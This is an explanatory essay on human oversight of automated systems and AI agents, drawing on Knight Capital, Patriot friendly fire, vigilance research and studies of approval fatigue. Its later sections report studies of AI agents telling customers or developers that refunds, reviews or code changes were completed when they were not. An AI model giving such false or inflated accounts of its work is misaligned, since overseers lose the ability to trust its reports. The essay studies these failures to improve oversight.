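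**Accepting the delay** means that the agent raises the alarm and waits. If every compromised server infects another every 90 seconds, the attacker controls two servers after 90 seconds and four after 180, so an engineer who acts at 210 seconds has to deal with four instead of one. The shop might still prefer that to an agent mistakenly shutting down payments on the busiest day of the year. Waiting is harder to defend when it harms other people, such as customers whose card details are on the second server.

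The shop can combine these options by authorising the agent to isolate a server at once and leaving the engineer to decide whether to wipe or reconnect it. Isolation has to happen within 90 seconds, but the engineer's decision can usually wait until they have read the logs.

### Knight Capital: time to stop, but no rule for stopping

Automated systems created this problem long before AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US trading in listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a software error that went on for about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in a settlement order, and Knight neither admitted nor denied most of its findings.

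According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the error began in the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician updating it missed one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had activated that code. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that notified the old code when an order was complete, without retesting the code. When trading opened, the eighth server kept sending orders that the market had already filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

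Knight's people had decided very little beforehand about when the system should stop. They had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit didn't block new orders. The main tool for monitoring risk relied on a person watching the screen. It raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's staff could still have greatly changed the outcome. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that pointed to the fault. But Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw the large positions building up. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. One attempted fix removed the new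 code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes to switch off the faulty system, a long time for a case often used as an example of machines moving too fast for people. They ran out of time because they tried to understand the fault before stopping it. An automatic limit, or an instruction to disconnect first and investigate later, would have required no diagnosis. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

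### Trading halts

Stock exchanges use a stop of this kind for the whole market. Under US rules in force since 2013, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

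Regulators and exchanges chose years in advance what thresholds would trigger a halt and how long it would last, so nobody has to work out on the day whether a fall is a panic, a software fault or a reasonable response to bad news. The halt is a pre-authorised holding action that leaves decisions about buying and selling to traders, who can use the 15 minutes to read the news and change or withdraw their orders. It would not have stopped Knight, whose orders moved the prices of particular shares without pulling down the whole index.

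A rule that everyone knows can also change the behaviour it is meant to control. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. Shares hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the system. It said the halts had drawn prices towards the threshold, as investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

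### Patriot: a minute to decide, with most of the decision already made

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and guides missiles to intercept them. It classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

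A human crew made the decision to fire a Patriot missile at the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says that the crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence.

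Other people had made most of the decision beforehand. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms.

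The crew could still have held their fire, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting might have killed them. They also had little other information to check the screen against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider view of the airspace. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the US investigation found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined.

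Such errors were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If a system mistakes a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, it will raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. As with the shop's new backup program, how often an alarm is right depends on what else is happening, and a crew with one minute to decide can't work that out.

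The causes within the army went back years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, found that tests had already shown Patriot could misclassify objects, but that this finding had not been included in operator training. As designers added automation, the crew's job gradually shifted from operating the system to supervising it, while training still concentrated on routine drills.

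Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that a US Army briefing recommended running Patriot manually. The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", apparently meaning batteries that operate cut off from headquarters, as the one that shot down the Tornado had. Manual control addresses only part of the problem, because the crew that shot down the Tornado made the launch decision themselves but had little means of checking the information the system gave them.

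### Human control of military decisions

The case for letting machines fire without waiting for a person is strongest in missile defence. In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success. It recommended more operator control after the friendly-fire deaths, but accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. If twenty missiles arrive together, a crew that needs a minute for each won't have time to consider most of them before they land.

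According to Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he had never heard anyone oppose using AI to intercept incoming missiles, or anyone argue that it should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He saw the difficulty in cases between the two, such as an aircraft on its way to bomb South Korea when there is no time to involve a person. He asked how certain the system would have to be, and how many people might die if it made a mistake.

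US policy, as revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks are also exempt from the special review that other autonomous weapons need.

Critics reply that the need for speed is partly a choice. If one army removes the pause for human judgement, its opponents have a reason to remove theirs, and a false alarm can then set off an exchange of fire before anyone has understood it. A missile shield also differs from a weapon that hunts for targets, because the shield protects a known place against objects that are unlikely to be mistaken for civilians. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects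 nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, area and duration, along with supervision that lets a person intervene in time. When an interception takes seconds, such limits give people more control than supervision does, because people set them while there is still time to think.

The United States and China both endorsed human control in November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China said in its account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that AI should remain "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but didn't describe them. According to a Voice of America report that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained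 that agreement.

Even Bessent's version of the commitment doesn't specify when a person has to take part in the decision or how much that person must be able to judge. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have met the requirement, as would an officer who approves a list of targets a month ahead or a soldier who has a minute to press a button.

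## Why people stop checking repetitive work

Unlike the Patriot crew, a clerk who reviews the shop's refunds has time to check them. But when the work is repetitive, people gradually stop checking.

Bainbridge explained much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they can't automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge called this job "very boring but very responsible" and argued that it gives people no chance to gain or keep the abilities it demands. At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

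### Attention over a long watch

Norman Mackworth ran the first major laboratory studies of watchkeeping in the 1940s. In his test, people watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial and report the rare occasions when it jumps two steps instead of one. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that performance in Mackworth's studies clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their results could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

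Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may want stronger evidence before reporting one. They may also stop looking and think about something else, but this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two causes.

Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can't watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and people don't watch an alarm closely if it has worked well for a long time.

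These findings apply most directly to a person on the loop, such as a clerk who watches refunds on a screen. With an approval prompt, by contrast, the agent requests permission for one particular action and waits for an answer. The clerk can't overlook the prompt but can answer it without reading it. Bainbridge described a similar problem with operators who are made to keep a log so that they pay attention, since they can copy down the numbers without noticing what they are.

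### Missing what is rare

People often miss rare errors even when they can look for as long as they like. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with radiologists who read breast X-rays. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 specialists at a hospital, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the specialists read showed cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer.

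The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Cancer was rarer in the clinic, but the settings also differed because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue, however, that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe the patients are real.

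Psychologists separate two possible reasons for such misses. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from a harmless case. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. If *H* is the share of targets a person reports, *F* is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, then:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

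criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The radiologists reported cancer in 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Calculated from average rates, their criterion was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so they required more evidence to report cancer in the clinic, where it was rare. They were also worse at telling cancer cases from healthy ones in the clinic, with a sensitivity of about 1.4 against 1.8 in the laboratory. These values are rough because they combine different readers, and the difference in false alarms may be due to chance.

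*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals were affected about as much as novices. The average effect may be overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results.

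This reluctance is often sensible. Suppose one in 1,000 of the refund agent's payments is wrong, and a warning sign, such as a recently changed bank account, accompanies 90% of the wrong payments and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 payments, 90 wrong ones and 4,995 correct ones will carry the sign. A clerk who stops every payment with the sign will be right less than 2% of the time, and will probably learn to ignore it. Ignoring the sign spares thousands of customers a delay, but it is a bad policy if one wrong payment costs the shop more than about 55 needless stops.

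People are most likely to miss the rarest errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

People can also miss an obvious error if it isn't the kind they are looking for. In an experiment described in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans, and only four radiologists reported it. A clerk checking refund amounts may similarly fail to notice that a refund is going to the wrong customer.

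Some of these misses may come from daydreaming. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This explanation competes with the idea of a stricter criterion, since a clerk whose mind is wandering isn't weighing the evidence at all.

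### Deferring to a system that is usually right

A clerk who does notice something odd still has to choose between their own judgement and the agent's. Suppose each claim should be either paid or refused, the agent is right 99% of the time and the clerk 95%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 590 of every 10,000 claims. The agent will be right on about 495 of those and the clerk on about 95.

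So a clerk who always defers to the agent when they disagree will be right more often than one who always overrules it, but will catch none of the agent's mistakes. The shop pays for the review because of those 95 claims, and the clerk may have no way to tell them from the other 495. Overruling the agent more often wouldn't by itself solve this. In the face-matching experiment described earlier, people with the final say were less accurate than the system alone.

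Bainbridge thought this kind of checking was impossible in some jobs. If a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a person can't judge whether each of the computer's decisions is correct. At most, they can say whether a decision looks acceptable. To let people check the details, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that made it less efficient. The argument is weaker when the person has information the computer doesn't. For example, a clerk may know that the courier lost a van full of parcels last week.

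### Losing the skill to judge

People who rarely do a task get worse at it. Bainbridge pointed out that operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and that they forget what they seldom use. The first people to supervise an automatic system have usually done the work by hand, but their successors have not. At the shop, a clerk who has decided refunds for ten years may sense that a complaint is false, while a new clerk who has only approved the agent's decisions has had little chance to learn to do this.

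This also makes emergencies harder to handle. Bainbridge reported that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over starts without that knowledge, usually when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal. The engineer who needs two minutes to read the server logs will need longer after the agent has read them for a year. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, because people get so little practice from running them.

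### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether people stop an agent from taking a dangerous action. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and told them they were taking part in a coding study. The testers worked with a programming agent that asked for permission as it worked. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did not run it, because only the text had changed.

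The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The other figures in this table follow from how often the two disagreed, which Anthropic also reported.

| | Automatic reviewer blocked it | Automatic reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

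Adding the testers' decisions to the automatic reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automatic reviewer blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed, which are the ones where the shop would most want a second opinion. People might do better if the automatic reviewer sent them only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment did not test that.

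The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall comes from comparing different people and doesn't show that any one person got worse. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was chosen at random. If it wasn't, the testers who saw the command after answering 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

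The testers also weren't working on their own projects. Someone who would refuse to delete their own files may not care what happens to a practice system. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study recorded only whether they approved the command, so the results don't show whether those who approved it hadn't read it, hadn't understood it, or had read it and assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

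Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the automatic reviewer stopped in the experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The results are good evidence that a prompt doesn't make people check, but they are a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a dangerous command in their own work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automatic review is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment to explain why it was making automatic review the default.

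People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The 34 who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

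Several differences could explain the gap. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were out of bounds, so participants met them often, and the whole session took only a few minutes. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, where a programmer might see only a line of code. The unwanted actions were also different. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that few people would mind, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

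### What an approval rate can't show

The 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code doesn't prove that users are careless, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many click by reflex. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user who rejects those 10 and another 20 that look doubtful would have the same 97% approval rate as a careless user who rejects 30 at random and lets nearly all of the dangerous ones through.

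The rate also leaves out actions that no longer produce a prompt. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

Even a user who reads every prompt may not get enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

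Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically reviewed ones. The gap remained at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

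These percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of them, or 63, would be harmful. If it flagged 3,000 of 100,000 automatic sessions, 2.4% of them, or 72, would be harmful. Automatic review would then have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. The true difference could also be larger than the published one. Finding out would require knowing how many sessions of each kind the system flagged and how many harmful ones it missed.

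Users also chose between manual approval and automatic review. Those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on live systems, where mistakes are more serious. Their sessions would then contain more serious harm even if they checked just as well. The comparison supports the experiment's result with evidence from real work, but it can't show that switching a given user to automatic review would prevent harm.

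According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness in their responses to a US government consultation. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

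### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A survey from August and September 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond careless people. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they worked with programming agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For each type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

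Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers can return to code later, but an approval prompt interrupts other work and requires them to predict the effect of an action that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code.

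Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at what the agents asked to do.

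These answers are self-reported, and approving without a close look can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless. The survey also can't establish cause. Developers who approve freely may run into more problems and so hear more about them. Some may have shifted their attention from approvals to the agent's output, since 57% said they watched it and stepped in when necessary.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people check depends on how much they trust the agent, how important the task is, the possible consequences of an action, and how much time they have. The researchers warn companies not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because the user may only be tired. If a clerk approves 200 refunds late on a Friday, the shop shouldn't conclude that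 the clerk would be happy for the agent to pay refunds without asking.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities needed to supervise it.

One explanation is that people struggle to use an agent and supervise it at the same time. The agent works faster than anyone can review, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code must be right if it passes its tests. Because these shortcuts usually work, the user gets less practice in judging the work, becomes worse at it, and is even more tempted to take shortcuts.

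Mitchell and colleagues add that users' fatigue may change the agent too. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans over correct work. Those summaries would make it even easier to approve work without checking it. This loop could arise without anyone intending it, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility that no one has observed in full.

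The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for inattention. Much of the evidence for damage comes from older kinds of automation, users' own accounts, or studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within single sessions, so it can't show whether people lose skill over months.

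Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent acts and people have to follow its plan while it is running. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Experienced users of Claude Code may already be adapting when they interrupt the agent instead of approving each action, but this relies on watching for long periods, which people are bad at.

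Better tools that explain what the agent is doing and keep clearer records won't solve the problem on their own, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that they will. An explanation only helps someone who has the attention and knowledge to assess it, and a wrong one can mislead them. Screen design can't make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

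*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed in the laboratory to stop people missing rare targets. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference, and forcing them to wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Studies disagree on whether a second reader helps. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, however, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without careful checking. A similar preview of what an action will change might help, though the survey can't show that the diffs caused the extra care.

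Planting known errors has worked better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where the target was, the students found more of the real targets. In a further experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. If the shop plants refunds that are too large, its clerks may get better at spotting those without getting better at noticing payments to the wrong person.

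Many airports already insert fake images of weapons into bag scans and tell screeners when they have found one. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' work in a similar way, and giving people who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Bainbridge warned that operators may stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often.

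Mitchell and colleagues also want people to do some of the work regularly without AI so that they keep their skills. Deciding 30 of the shop's 600 daily claims this way, at two minutes each, would take the clerks a total of an hour a day.

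## Judging finished work when the outcome is ambiguous

Someone who doesn't approve an agent's actions one by one can still judge the finished work. Suppose the refund agent reports that it settled all 600 of the day's claims, and the shop's software confirms that every payment matches an order and stays under the limit. Even then, the manager may be unable to tell whether the agent did the job well.

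The software checks only part of what the manager wants. It can confirm that a customer paid $40 for a kettle and got $40 back, but not that the kettle was broken. A mistake may also cause harm later or to someone else, as when the agent refuses an honest customer's claim and the customer shops elsewhere without complaining. The agent's report may leave out a failure, such as twelve payments that the bank returned. People may also disagree about what counts as success. If the agent pays every claim under $20 without question, the manager may be satisfied because the queue is empty, while the accountant objects that the company is giving money away.

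### Good results, bad procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much a check on the end result can miss. They ran three models through simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, using a benchmark that judges mainly whether the agent reached the right outcome. They then searched the successful conversations for broken rules, false statements, and customers' wishes or questions that the agent ignored. Depending on the model and the business, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one such fault. One model made arithmetic errors in refund calculations and invented flight details.

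Those figures count a trivial misstatement the same as a forbidden payment. They also rely on marking by an AI model, although the researchers checked all 131 flagged airline cases by hand and confirmed about 94% of its verdicts.

Cao and colleagues also found that the benchmark's checks sometimes gave conflicting results. In some tasks, the agent took a legitimate route that the designers hadn't planned for, and one check passed the result while another failed it because the agent had changed the database. The manager and the accountant could settle their disagreement by writing down what counts as a good refund decision, but the benchmark had written policies and these conflicts still occurred.

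### Reports of work that didn't happen

An agent can also fail and report success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed in 895 of the 4,029 retail conversations, and in nearly half of those failures they told the customer they had done what was asked. That is about one in ten of all retail conversations. In a typical case, the agent announces a refund, but the database has no record of one.

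False success made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the service. Advani treats this as only a hint that independent checking helps, because just one of the three fields allowed it. The shop's customers can check too, but only once the money is due.

A second AI model may miss many of the false successes if the shop asks it to find them by reading the conversations. The five models that Advani tried did little better than guessing, because they took confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished. A much simpler program that looked for telltale word patterns caught 72% of false successes when it could flag one conversation in ten, compared with 13% for the best AI judge. Half of the program's flags were false alarms. Newer models may judge better, but comparing each promised refund with the payment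 record would be a more direct test.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for developers during real programming work. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. Many of these claims accompanied real work. In one case, the agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but reported "Done" after sending the result to the wrong copy of the project.

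In a separate set of cases, where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with a median under six minutes. These figures exclude the user's reading and thinking time and the effects of errors that nobody challenged.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents admit to unfinished work in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models file-review tasks, such as checking a payments service before its release, and counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

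Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. So even a true claim to have opened every file was weak evidence that the agent had found every defect. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

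False reports become more likely when another system handles the last step. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the rate of false reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The refund agent is in a similar position if it sends a payment instruction and can't see whether the bank carried it out.

### Silent defects

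A silent defect is an error in finished work that passes the checks available to the reviewer. *Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people notice such defects when an agent hands them finished code.

The 36 participants each worked through six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another, and had an obvious defect in the third. The order varied between participants. Obvious defects failed the automatic checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem, while silent defects passed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

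One task resembled the shop's bookkeeping. The code had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The silent defect was that the code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them too. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should have been zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another, which merged back-to-back classes into a single time slot.

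Overall, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 in the second. They checked the agent's work about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were much better at recognising a defect.

Their confidence was a weak indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their earlier mistakes barely lowered these ratings.

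Most people who missed a defect had done some checking. The table covers the 71 tasks with a silent defect, from the first extra check to the repair.

| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop came at the second step, where many people only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, participants saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

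Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Heart rate and eye movements, recorded with a watch and smart glasses, did not reliably indicate who was checking well.

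A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all task orders, participants did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the obvious one.

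The shop's clerks could do better than these participants, because they know their own business and some participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But the clerks could also do worse, because people are more likely to miss rare errors. A third of the tasks in the experiment contained a silent defect, whereas only one in a hundred of a clerk's claims might have one.

### Plans and passing tests as proof

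For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they oversee programming agents. Many treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One developer read the plan and looked at the end result, but said, "I don't care what it does in between." Developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct and skimmed summaries for signs of trouble.

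Some people trusted the agent most with work they knew least about. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code.

An agent writes its plan before the work, so the plan can't show what happened during the work. The refund agent may plan to apply the current returns policy and then open last year's version. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and if the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

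Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations, since developers can't read everything an agent produces. One participant argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured exactly what they wanted. People would then have less to read, but they would still have to recognise a bad test.

People may struggle to judge finished work when the outcome is ambiguous. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged assertions, which are short statements that a program's result must satisfy. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing, and were equally confident about both. Plain-language explanations didn't improve their accuracy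 overall, and poor explanations made them more confident than no explanation did.

The interviews can't show how common these habits are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when most participants were giving agents fairly small tasks. Practice also varied. One developer read and approved every line of code in serious projects, because colleagues relied on them to know how it worked.

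### How an undetected error adds up

In repetitive work, an error that nobody notices can recur every day:

harmed cases = cases per day × error rate × days until discovery

If the refund agent decides 600 claims a day, gets 1% wrong, and nobody notices for 30 days, it will make 180 wrong decisions (600 × 0.01 × 30). Each one might be too small to attract attention.

Clerks also make mistakes, perhaps more than an agent does, but two clerks are less likely to misread the policy in the same way, and one may correct the other. A single agent can apply the same misreading to every claim of a certain kind. That consistency also helps with corrections, because once the shop understands the error, it can search its records for all the claims that fit the pattern.

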